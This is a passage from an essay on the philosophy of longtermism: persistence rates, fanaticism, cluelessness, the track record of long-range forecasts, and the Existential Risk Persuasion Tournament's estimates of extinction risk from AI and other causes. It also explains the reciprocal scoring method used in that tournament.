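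### When nobody knows the rate

Tarsney does not settle on one value of *r*, and uncertainty about it favours the grant. Suppose we are 99% confident that *r* is 0.01 and give a 1% chance that it is 0.000001. The first case adds 0.99 × 100 = 99 years to the expected duration of the difference, and the second adds 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 years. About 99% of the expected duration comes from a case we consider only 1% likely. Averaging the two rates first would give an *r* of 0.0099 and an expected duration of only 101 years.

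If a thousand years then passed without an erasing event, we should change our minds about *r*. At a rate of 0.01, a difference has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting that long, so the 1% probability would rise to more than 99%. Each further century of survival would be evidence that the difference was durable.

Nobody has the data to say how likely each value of *r* is, so Tarsney asks only what minimum probability a reasonable person must give to the favourable assumptions. He proposes at least 1 in 1,000 for space settlement and, given settlement, at least 1 in 1,000 for an *r* of 0.000001 or lower. These two minimums alone make the grant worth 47 times as much as the supplements.

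Tarsney also considers a future in which settlers use all of each star's energy to run computers that support 10<sup>25</sup> happy simulated lives. If we add a one-in-a-million chance of that, and a 1% chance that settlers travel at 80% of the speed of light, the grant is worth at least 160 billion times as much as the supplements. A referee thought the chances of very fast travel and simulated lives might be as small as 10<sup>−1000</sup>, which would make both irrelevant. Tarsney calls this overconfident, and he is surely right, since nobody knows enough about future engineering to justify a probability that small.

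But the argument for giving good outcomes a minimum probability also applies to bad ones. Ruling out a galaxy full of misery would be just as overconfident, and that possibility would be multiplied by the same enormous numbers. Tarsney considers a milder version of this worry, in which civilisations wander between good and bad states until their expected value is close to zero. He replies that an almost exact balance of good and bad would be an improbable coincidence. That is a good reason to think the expected value isn't zero, but not a reason to think it is positive.

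### The charge of fanaticism

The grant has a 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> chance of making the difference between survival and extinction. Its advantage over the supplements also requires settlement and a very low *r*, which together have a one-in-a-million chance on Tarsney's minimum probabilities. If a philanthropist had made one such grant every second since the Big Bang, there would be less than a 1% chance that any of them had prevented extinction with both conditions met.

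Critics call it fanaticism to let such tiny probabilities decide what to do. Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem with a story in which an unarmed mugger promises Pascal an astronomical reward tomorrow in exchange for his wallet today. However little Pascal believes him, the mugger can raise the reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. The charge also challenges Greaves and colleagues' argument that longtermism is a duty. They say that you must wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, because much is at stake and the sacrifice is small, and that the same reasoning applies to protecting future generations. But you can see the child and will almost certainly save her, so the example doesn't show that you must act when the chance of success is tiny.

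Ignoring probabilities below some threshold, the obvious remedy, has awkward consequences. Suppose you would always accept a 1% cut in your chance of success, say from 50% to 49.5%, in return for saving ten times as many lives. Each trade seems reasonable, but after 3,000 of them your chance of success is less than one in ten trillion. To avoid this, you must at some point refuse a tenfold gain because of a tiny loss of probability, and it is hard to see where. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every solution to this puzzle has some unattractive result, and Hayden Wilkinson concludes that we should accept fanaticism as the least bad option.

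Tarsney measures how much the case for the grant depends on extreme outcomes by calculating how much probability we would have to ignore, at both the best and the worst ends, before the supplements came out ahead. On pessimistic assumptions, that probability may be 10<sup>−18</sup> or less. It is around 10<sup>−8</sup> for someone who puts *p* at one in ten million and thinks settlement and durable civilisations are more likely than not. The charge of fanaticism therefore applies to some longtermists much more than to others.

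He has also proposed a rule that sometimes allows people to ignore small probabilities. It always requires them to prefer one option to another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value in the world, and a better chance of reaching some. When we are already very unsure how much value the world contains, an option with a small chance of an enormous gain can meet this condition. He thinks we are probably unsure enough that even this rule requires the grant, but that other reasonable estimates could reverse the result.

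Another reply is that one donor's chance of making a difference is tiny only because her donation is small. Benjamin Todd has estimated that $100 billion of spending could lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and nobody would call a government fanatical for acting on a 1% chance. This reply works for *p*, because the effects of many grants add up, but it doesn't work for *r* or for space settlement. If civilisations are fragile, the effects of all the grants fade quickly together, and a larger budget doesn't spread that risk.

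### Which acts qualify

Thorstad (2021), in *The scope of longtermism*, accepts that long-term effects outweigh everything else in some decisions, but thinks there are fewer such decisions than longtermists suppose. His example of one is funding the Space Guard Survey, a set of projects paid for by the US Congress that has found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, at a cost of $70 million. He assumes that such an asteroid hits the Earth once in 600,000 years, that an undetected one would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, and that 10<sup>13</sup> people are still to come. He puts the cost at about $7 per life saved.

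These figures give 10<sup>13</sup> × 1/6,000 × 1/1,000,000, or about 1,700 lives, at roughly $42,000 each. The $7 figure leaves out the 1-in-6,000 chance of an impact. At $42,000 per life, the survey would be worse value than vitamin A. It would be excellent value again if an impact had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing extinction, or if the future population were a thousand times larger, and neither assumption is absurd. So even Thorstad's best case depends on numbers that nobody knows to within a factor of a thousand.

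He then describes three features of a decision that make long-term effects less likely to dominate. His main example is a philanthropist who pays to prevent childhood blindness. Beckstead had suggested that the long-term benefits, such as faster economic development, might outweigh the benefit of being able to see.

Thorstad calls the first feature rapid diminution, meaning that larger long-term effects quickly become less likely. If an effect ten times as large is a hundredth as likely, each step up in size adds only a tenth as much expected value as the step before, and the total stays modest. If it is a fifth as likely, each step adds twice as much, and most of the expected value comes from the largest effects. Rapid diminution is plausible for a single child. She may grow up to run a large company, but the region's population, culture and economy would probably have developed much as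 they did without her. It is less plausible for extinction, because it requires confidence that *r* is high, and even a small chance of a low *r* means that most of the expected value comes from long-lasting effects.

Possible good and bad effects may also cancel out. The child may go on to fight climate change or become a major polluter. She may found a world government or lead the opposition to it, and nobody knows which would be better. Thorstad thinks that with so little evidence either way, we should put the expected value of her long-term influence close to zero. In the asteroid case, we have evidence from craters, orbits and computer models of impacts, so there is less reason to expect the effects to cancel out.

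Thorstad's remaining feature is that people are unaware of some of their options. Perhaps treating seventeen particular children on particular days would greatly improve the course of history. A donor with $5,000 cannot find those children, and in practice she chooses between about half a dozen charities. It would be unfair to judge her against an option she could not have considered. But if she is free to support any cause, she needs to know of only one act with large and lasting benefits, and funding pandemic research may be one. Thorstad's argument therefore shows that long-term effects rarely determine the choice between two charities for the blind, but it does not show the same for the choice between causes.

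Some longtermists would accept most of this. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) note that the standard case for longtermism covers only a few risks and a few choices. They distinguish it from the more ambitious claim that the far future should guide nearly all decisions, even after society has spent much more on the best-known risks. Thorstad's objections count more against the ambitious claim than against the standard case.

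### Which way an act pushes

Even a lasting effect is no use to a longtermist unless she knows whether it is good. James Lenman argued in 2000 that we are almost entirely ignorant of the consequences of what we do, and that this undermines any morality based on consequences. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), replies that only one of two kinds of ignorance is a serious problem.

Suppose you stop your car to let someone cross the road. The delay changes when you and the drivers behind you get home, which may change which children they conceive, and one of those children may become a tyrant. But if you drive on, a different child may become one. You have no reason to think either outcome more likely, so the two possibilities cancel when you compare expected values, and you can decide based on the pedestrian's convenience. Philosophers often distrust this kind of reasoning because dividing the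 possibilities differently can give different probabilities. Greaves argues that the reasoning is much less troublesome here than Lenman supposed.

Giving away malaria nets is different, because we have conflicting evidence about the indirect effects. If more children survive, the population may grow and put pressure on land and water. Parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer of them. Healthier adults may invent more and pollute more. Each of these is a reason to expect the long-term effects to be good or bad, and there is no reason to think they balance exactly. We can't ignore them as we ignored the tyrants, but we don't know how to add them up, a problem Greaves calls complex cluelessness.

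Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. The distinction may be hard to draw because even stopping the car burns a little extra fuel and sets an example of courtesy, which gives us slight evidence about the long run. If slight evidence is enough to prevent cancellation, few acts are simple. On a more forgiving view, ignorance comes in degrees, and a donor should worry about conflicting evidence when it is strong enough to outweigh the effects she can see.

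The evidence conflicts even for efforts to prevent extinction, which might seem to avoid the problem. A machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, and Thorstad mentions the worry that deflection technology might create more danger than it removes. Suppose some reasonable experts think a $20 billion system would lower the chance of extinction by one in two million, while others think misuse would raise it by one in a million. If 100 trillion people are still to come, the system's expected effect could be anywhere from 50 million lives saved to 100 million lost. The same money spent on vitamin A would save nearly seven million lives.

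*Maximal Cluelessness* (Mogensen 2021) considers the maximality rule for cases like this. The rule allows a person without precise probabilities to choose any option unless another does better on every set of probabilities she considers reasonable. The system does better than the supplements on some sets and worse on others, so the rule allows both. Cutting a billion dollars from the system's cost and using the money to save another 333,000 lives would not change this, because the range would still run from a great gain to a great loss. The supplements also have uncertain long-run effects, which widen the disagreement between the sets. Mogensen concludes that many priorities effective altruists recommend are hard to reconcile with apparently reasonable ideas about deep uncertainty.

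Defenders of precise probabilities can answer that a donor has to choose anyway, and that she does better to use her best guess than a range. A single estimate keeps her choices consistent, while the maximality rule may permit almost any choice. But when the evidence conflicts, her best guess could easily have been different, and with stakes this large, a small change in it reverses the decision. If the maximality rule is right, longtermists may still fund asteroid defence, but they can no longer say that people who don't are making a mistake.

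### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Both sides of the asteroid dispute can describe what they are worried about. In 2021 Joe Roussos, a philosopher at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, raised the more difficult problem that the effects that matter most may be ones nobody has imagined. Virmajoki made much the same point about scenarios. If a donor doesn't know what the main effects of her act could be, she cannot assign them probabilities.

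Greaves and MacAskill discuss this problem in the 2025 version of "The Case for Strong Longtermism". They imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to secure the future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force, because it had not occurred to them that science could transform the world. Greaves and MacAskill answer that missing a possibility is like missing any other piece of information. New information might change our decision, but we can still act rationally on what we have now. They also suggest adding a "catch-all" outcome for everything we have not thought of, and giving it a probability and a value like the rest.

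It is hard to decide what value to give unforeseen consequences. Simon Grant and John Quiggin proposed in 2013 that people should look at how those of similar past decisions turned out. That is sensible for a new chemical. Manufacturers adopted CFCs as safe refrigerants in the 1930s, and chemists realised in the 1970s that they damage the ozone layer, so a regulator has some reason to expect unpleasant surprises from the next new chemical. But we have no results from past attempts to improve the next million years. Setting the value at zero would amount to claiming that good and bad surprises balance.

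Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) says a longtermist must show, after allowing for unknown effects, both that her act makes the outcome she wants more likely and that this outcome is better. Asteroid defence may fail the first test if it leads to misuse that nobody has foreseen. Survival may fail the second if the future contains forms of suffering that nobody can yet describe. Greaves and MacAskill's reply answers the charge that the donor is irrational, but their medieval longtermists could make the same defence, and those longtermists were wrong about what would help.

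### Looking for lasting effects in history

Economic historians have studied how long the effects of past events last. Thorstad points to several effects that faded surprisingly fast. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. In Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no statistically significant differences in measures such as population, poverty and consumption between the most and least damaged areas half a century after American bombing.

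Other effects appear to have lasted for centuries. Nathan Nunn found that the African regions that lost the most people to the slave trade are poorer today, and he and Leonard Wantchekon found less trust there. Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nunn linked traditional farming with ploughs to a sharper division of work between men and women. Joseph Henrich and others have traced some features of Western psychology to the medieval Church's rules about marriage. Thorstad notes that such findings are rare, and that most of these events also had immediate effects of comparable importance. The slave trade, for example, was a catastrophe for the people it enslaved.

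The statistics are also open to doubt. Neighbouring places resemble one another, so a hundred districts may provide far fewer than a hundred independent pieces of evidence. If slave raids and present-day poverty both cluster on the same coast, an analyst who treats each district as independent will find a strong connection even if there is none. The economist Morgan Kelly tested this in 2019 by replacing the variables in well-known persistence studies with random numbers that varied smoothly across the map. The random numbers often explained present-day outcomes as well as the real history did. Many of the original findings are therefore less certain than they looked, though they may still be true.

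Better statistics would still leave *r* largely unknown, because history is too short. A difference has a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years if *r* is 0.0001, and is almost certain to last that long if *r* is 0.00000001, so one difference that did is only weak evidence for either value over the other. To be 95% confident that *r* is below Tarsney's threshold with settlement, we would need about 22 independent differences that had all lasted a thousand years, and about 250,000 for his Earth-only threshold. Researchers would also have to include differences that faded, not just trace the origins of those that survive. Even then, they would have to argue that differences made by ploughs and churches are a good guide to how long a civilisation with advanced technology would last.

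Evidence about whether an effect is good or bad is easier to get. Investigators can find out within decades whether grants for pandemic research produce more vaccines or more laboratory accidents, and whether states that can deflect asteroids treat the technology as a weapon. If the direct effects are harmful, a low *r* would only make the harm last longer. If they are reliably good, the sceptic would have to argue that unnoticed effects are large enough to outweigh them, or that the benefits fade too quickly to matter.

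## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

To improve the far future, people must be able to foresee the effects of their actions, and those effects must last. Tarsney doubts that people can foresee them, partly because of forecasters' records. Accuracy falls significantly even over the modest periods that researchers have studied, so he suspects that it falls further over centuries or millennia. Few studies have measured the accuracy of long-range forecasts, and hardly any cover forecasts of more than about 30 years. These studies report success rates from 14% to about 80%.

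### Why old forecasts are hard to learn from

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been. His employer, Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how far to rely on such forecasts when making grants. He concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from past forecasting exercises.

Many old forecasts are too vague to check. In 1964 forecasters expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, without saying whether a computer that played chess well would count. Muehlhauser considers other forecasts precise enough to judge, such as one from 1977 that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. But whether that forecast was right depends on which cars one counts. New cars sold in 2000 averaged about 28.5 in the official test, while all the cars on the road averaged about 22.

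Sometimes the figures needed to check a forecast don't exist. One forecaster predicted in 1967 that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Researchers later found two sources to check this against, but the sources' figures differed substantially, and one covered only people aged 15 and over.

Most forecasters also left out probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration.

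The lack of a baseline, a simple method to compare the forecasts with, is just as serious. In 1980 forecasters predicted that the world's population would rise from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. It reached about 6.1 billion, so they were only about 4% too high. But anyone who extended the late-1970s growth rate of roughly 1.8% a year from 1975 would have predicted 6.4 billion, which is almost as accurate.

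Forecasters had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent exercises went back to check how accurate the forecasts were. Researchers also rarely assigned forecasters to different methods at random, so it is hard to tell which methods helped.

All this makes it uncertain how good long-range forecasts are, but it doesn't show that they are bad. Muehlhauser complains that most arguments on either side rely on anecdotes, with optimists listing forecasts that look prescient and pessimists listing ones that failed.

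### Forecasts of technology

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who became one of the most prominent futurists of the twentieth century, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener. It lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had eight experts grade each one on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" down to "What were they thinking?". Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that about 45% had an average grade of "Okay" or better. The forecasts with the best grades included satellite broadcasts direct to homes and the widespread use of computers in business, and those with the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

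Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser thinks they meant that they expected about that share of the forecasts to come true. They gave innovations on a separate "less likely" list chances of up to five in six, which supports his reading. If they gave each of the 100 forecasts a 92% chance, their Brier score was about 0.47 (lower is better). They would have scored 0.25 by giving every forecast a 50% chance, and 0.29 by giving every forecast a 65% chance.

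So they were overconfident, but they may still have known a lot. If well-informed people in 1967 would have given a typical item on the list a 20% chance, it took considerable skill to write a list on which 45% came true, but nobody asked such people at the time.

Kahn and Wiener's forecasts only had to come true by 2000. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) describes a harder test, which Fye and colleagues (2013) used. Each forecast gave a year for some technological event, and Fye and colleagues counted it as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of that year. For example, a forecast made in 1980 for 1990 succeeded if the event came between 1987 and 1993.

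Fye and colleagues found that about 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for 11 years or more. This is the clearest evidence that accuracy falls with distance, especially since the longer forecasts had wider margins for error. But accuracy was nearly the same for forecasts of one to five years and those of six to ten. The results don't cover forecasts of more than 20 years, which were excluded as outliers.

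Fye and colleagues concluded that long-term forecasts succeeded less often than random guesses would. Muehlhauser was not convinced by this comparison, because an analyst simulating random guesses has to choose the range of dates to guess from, and a narrow range around the right answer makes the guesses succeed more often. Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Longtermists mostly need to know whether something will happen, so a test of predicted dates may understate the accuracy of the forecasts they rely on.

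Muehlhauser then commissioned Mullins, who had worked on the earlier study, to do a follow-up on long-range forecasts. Mullins (2018) registered a plan in advance and published every forecast with the evidence used to judge it. The population and fuel efficiency forecasts above come from that collection. Muehlhauser found the results hard to learn from, for several of the reasons he had already given, and was not convinced by this study's random baseline either.

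Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, were much more positive, judging the overall accuracy of the forecasts they studied "quite high". They collected 81 forecasts of what ground warfare technology would be like in about 2020. The forecasts came from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them an adventure novel. At least four of a group of ten senior Army scientists scored each forecast from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true".

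Some of Kott and Perconti's rules favoured the forecasters. They counted a technology if any developed country had tested a complete system, offered it for sale or used it experimentally, even if no army had adopted it. Other rules worked against the forecasters, such as scoring a statement that something might be possible if research went well as a firm prediction that it would happen. The assessors also finished before 2020, so some technologies still had time to appear.

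The missing baseline matters more than any of these rules. One sample forecast is that a tank munition will be laser-guided, but Soviet tanks could already fire laser-guided missiles through their guns in the 1980s. The forecaster may well have meant something more advanced, but as Kott and Perconti worded it, the forecast was true before he made it. To measure foresight, they would have needed to know how many of the 81 technologies already existed and how many an ordinary officer would have expected.

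Accuracy also depended heavily on the subject. Kott and Perconti found large differences in accuracy between forecasts about technologies for gathering and processing information and forecasts about technologies with physical effects, such as weapons. Albright had found a similar divide in Kahn and Wiener's list, where about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. An overall success rate for technology forecasts therefore depends on how many of them are about computers and communications.

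The longest studies are among the smallest. In 1981 researchers predicted that nine developments in mental health care would occur within 30 years and that nine others would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions (72%) were correct. Someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about 5% of the time, so this is modest evidence of foresight, and only in one field.

### Political forecasts over 25 years

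Philip Tetlock's work on political forecasting avoids most of these problems. He asked experts multiple-choice questions, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same as a share of its budget. Someone choosing at random would be right a third of the time, which gave him a baseline. The experts also stated probabilities, so he could measure their calibration.

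People often cite Philip Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, for the claim that expert accuracy declines towards chance within five years. Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found that accuracy declined less than the claim had led him to expect. Most of the "long-term" forecasts in the book were for only three to five years ahead, because few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due.

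Tetlock and colleagues (2023) later published results for longer periods. In 1988 and 1997, experts had judged the chances of certain events within 5, 10 and 25 years. To give the experts a fair chance, Tetlock and colleagues chose two things that rarely change: which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders run. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but not changes to borders. Accuracy also fell faster on topics where specialists had no advantage even over shorter periods.

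The researchers checked whether the results depended on luck by rescoring the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had built a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Twenty-five years of history is a small sample, so a single event can change which forecasters look more accurate.

A forecaster can get an excellent score on events this rare without knowing much. Suppose that five out of 100 countries acquire nuclear weapons over 25 years. Someone who gives every country a 5% chance has a Brier score of 0.0475, close to the perfect score of 0. A specialist who gives a 40% chance to ten suspicious countries, including four of the five, and 1% to the rest scores 0.034. Her score looks only slightly better, even though her forecast would help a government decide which ten countries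 to watch.

These results suggest that forecasts lose accuracy faster on some questions than on others. Longtermists could argue that expertise might help forecast human survival far ahead, because survival, like the number of nuclear powers, changes slowly. But specialists in 1988 could study decades of successful and abandoned nuclear programmes, while forecasters of human extinction have no past cases to study.

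### Were the famous futurists any good?

Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, wanted to know whether the record of past futurists was a reason to dismiss such claims. He commissioned Arb Research, a small research consultancy, to score predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the three best-known science fiction writers of their generation. He reported the results in 2022 in "The track record of futurists seems ... fine":

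| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Correct, leaving out the ambiguous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% |
| Heinlein | 13 | 41 | 7 | 24% |

Karnofsky thought Heinlein had done badly but the other two had done reasonably well, because many of their predictions were far from obvious. He concluded that the record gives no strong reason to believe long-range forecasting is hopeless.

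Dan Luu, a software engineer, reached a much harsher conclusion later that year. He reviewed the predictions of well-known futurists and found that most were wrong or too vague to score. He put the inventor Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at about 7%. He also thought the scoring behind Karnofsky's conclusion was too generous.

Much of the difference comes from the choice of forecasters. Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were famous mainly for their stories, but many of the people Luu examined were famous for their predictions. Bold claims attract readers, so professional futurists may be less accurate than other people who think carefully about the future. The economist Bryan Caplan, by contrast, won the first 23 of his public bets to be decided, mostly by betting against people who expected dramatic change. His record shows good judgement about which bets to accept, but not that he could have predicted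 the dramatic changes that did occur.

How predictions are scored matters just as much. If we count Asimov's 14 ambiguous predictions as wrong, his success rate falls from 44% to 35%, and if we count them as right, it rises to 56%. Kurzweil once claimed that 86% of his predictions for 2009 were essentially correct, while volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong judged fewer than half of a similar set to be true. Luu's figure for Kurzweil is lower, at 7%, but the three assessments did not all cover the same predictions.

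Arb's researchers tried to account for difficulty by rating each prediction on a scale from things people already knew to things that no trend suggested. But they did this decades later, when it is hard to judge how strange a correct prediction once seemed, so ratings made in 1964 would have been better.

Karnofsky and Luu could both be right about the people they studied. Karnofsky's evidence is enough to reject the claim that nobody can say anything useful about technology several decades ahead. But it doesn't show that a reader in 1964 could have told which half of Clarke's predictions to believe, and someone using them to decide how to spend money would have needed to know which half was right.

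### From 20 years to 1,000

David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt address the longer horizon in "What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?", a chapter in the 2025 collection edited by Greaves and colleagues. Bernard's *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, for Rethink Priorities, uses data from randomised trials to estimate how quickly forecasts become noisier. Development economists sometimes follow people for years after a programme, so he could compare statistical forecasts of its long-run effects with the measured effects.

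He interprets the data with an economic model by Webb, which works as follows. Before seeing any forecast, suppose you expect an act to make no difference in year *t*, and your uncertainty about this has variance *P*. Someone then gives you an unbiased estimate whose error has variance *N*(*t*). If both uncertainties follow bell curves, you should multiply the estimate by

*P* / (*P* + *N*(*t*)).

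If the error variance equals *P*, the expected effect is half the estimate. If it is 99 times *P*, the expected effect is a hundredth of the estimate. An enormous estimated benefit in the far future may therefore deserve less weight than a small one next year.

How far you should reduce an estimated benefit depends on how fast *N*(*t*) grows. Suppose the estimated benefit is the same every year. If *N*(*t*) grows in proportion to time, the benefit you should believe in eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, and the total over all years grows without limit. The years from 100 to 1,000 then add about as much to the total as the years from 1,000 to 10,000. If *N*(*t*) grows with the square of time, the total approaches a limit, and distant years soon add very little to it.

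Bernard found that noise increased only gradually. That is mildly encouraging for longtermists, but the trials covered years rather than centuries, and anti-poverty programmes may be a poor guide to other acts. The model also assumes that *P* stays the same at every horizon. If the variation in acts' true effects grows as fast as the noise, there is no reason to discount distant estimates more heavily.

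The same difficulty affects any attempt to extend a curve of accuracy. Suppose forecasters beat a simple baseline by 40% at five years and by 20% at 20 years. At least four curves fit those two figures exactly:

| How the advantage shrinks | 30 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By the same amount each year until it is gone | 7% | none | none |
| By half every 15 years | 13% | 0.5% | practically none |
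| By half each time the horizon quadruples | 16% | 9% | 3% |
| Towards a permanent 10% | 15% | 10% | 10% |

The last three differ by only about three percentage points at 30 years, roughly the longest range over which anyone has scored forecasts. At 1,000 years, they range from practically no foresight to a useful amount.

Mathematics alone cannot determine which curve is right. *On the Limits of Prediction* (2026) defines forecastability by how much current information can improve on a forecast based only on how often each outcome usually occurs. For processes that meet certain "mixing" conditions, which roughly means that their starting point matters less and less over time, forecastability eventually falls to zero, but the speed and shape of the decline can vary widely. If a process can end in one of several permanent states, its starting point can still matter indefinitely, because it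 may affect which state the process reaches. Greaves and colleagues' golf ball is an example, since a ball that starts near one hole is more likely to be found there however long you wait.

Tarsney's inference that accuracy over a millennium must be worse than accuracy over 20 years is itself a forecast, and nobody has tested it. It is a sensible guess for most questions, because people will have more time to make discoveries and change course. A longtermist who expects accuracy to level off is also guessing, but she has more to prove because she wants to spend money based on her foresight. The lack of proof that her foresight is worthless isn't enough to justify that spending.

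### What would settle the question

To measure long-range accuracy, researchers would need a large set of forecasts with dates, probabilities and rules for deciding the outcome. They should ask the same people about the same subjects at several horizons, such as 5, 10, 25 and 50 years. Otherwise, accuracy may fall at longer horizons only because people ask harder questions about the distant future. An institution likely to survive that long would have to keep the forecasts and promise to score them.

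Each forecast also needs a simple baseline for comparison. For population, that could be an extension of the current growth rate, and for borders, the assumption that nothing changes. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* reports that users of the forecasting sites PredictionBook and Metaculus tended to overestimate the chance that a question would resolve as yes, and that this tendency seemed to grow with the time until the answer was known. If that holds over decades, a baseline that assumes fewer changes could be more accurate than many human forecasters.

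Researchers need about 350 independent forecasts at each horizon to distinguish reliably between success rates of 60% and 70%. Forecasts for the same year are rarely independent, because one event can make many of them wrong. The collapse of the Soviet Union, for example, invalidated forecasts of borders, military budgets and oil production. Researchers would therefore have to start a new set of forecasts every few years and wait for each set to come due.

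In Manifund's *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, Bernard proposed paying people with proven short-term records to forecast the long-run results of randomised trials. If a trial began 15 years ago and its latest results are about to come out, researchers can check forecasts of its 15-year effects within months. This tests whether people can judge which effects last, though it is easier than forecasting 15 years ahead because the forecasters already know much of what has happened since the trial began.

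The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 collected forecasts for dates up to 2100, so researchers will eventually be able to score some at a horizon of 78 years. If those forecasts still beat simple baselines, we could rule out the curves in which accuracy falls fastest, but we probably couldn't choose between the slower ones.

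## What forecasters' records show about estimates of AI risk

We don't know whether someone who forecasts oil prices well over two years can be trusted about human extinction by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 partly to find out. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the same people answered questions that would resolve within a few years and questions about the rest of the century. If the best short-run forecasters had agreed with one another about extinction, that would have been a reason to take their view more seriously.

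### The tournament and its estimates

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or existential risk in general. Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but her table has 88 superforecasters answering the questions about AI.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants forecast alone, then debated in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed groups, revising their forecasts as they went. Many spent dozens of hours on it, and the institute offered prizes for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy. The paper gives a total of 172 questions, while some accounts give 59, probably because many questions covered several dates.

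These were the median estimates:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 9% | 20% |

"Extinction" here includes a fall to fewer than 5,000 people, and a "catastrophe" kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The expert figures for AI come from about 30 AI specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the figures for all causes, which people sometimes confuse with those for AI. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, even the institute's research director at one point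 gives the all-cause figures, 6% and 1%, as the estimates for AI alone.

The medians hide a lot of disagreement. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or more and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Those two figures differ by a factor of 48, while the groups' medians differ by a factor of eight. The experts' median is close to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of 5% by 2070, which he reached by argument.

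It is also unclear whom the experts represent. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. According to a reader's comment on the institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually worried about AI, or just unusually willing to spend months debating it.

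In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee told readers of the announcement that this probably affected the tournament's participants less, since experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even if the effect were a thousand times smaller, it would still change estimates by a factor of a thousand, far more than the gap between the medians.

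The groups disagreed less about priorities. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, both gave AI the largest share.

### Paying people to predict each other

The institute could wait to score forecasts for 2025, but not those for 2100. For dates after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic version, in which the organisers divide forecasters with strong records into two separate groups and pay each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other group's median.

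Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other could easily go wrong. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They could all say zero without doing any research, agree on 100 million after a quick search, or agree on 500 million after serious work. None of them would gain by departing from whichever answer the others gave. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, and expect such work to lead everyone to the same answer, they have to do it too to win the prize.

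Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical model. A forecaster chooses her forecast *f* to maximise

*U* = −*α*(*f* − *θ*)<sup>2</sup> − *π*(*f* − *f̄*)<sup>2</sup> − *C*(*e*),

where *θ* is the true answer, *f̄* is the average of the other forecasts and *C*(*e*) is the cost of her effort. The weight *α* measures how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, and *π* is the size of the prize for agreement. Her best forecast is a weighted average of what she believes and what she expects others to say:

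*f* = (*α* × E[*θ*] + *π* × E[*f̄*]) / (*α* + *π*).

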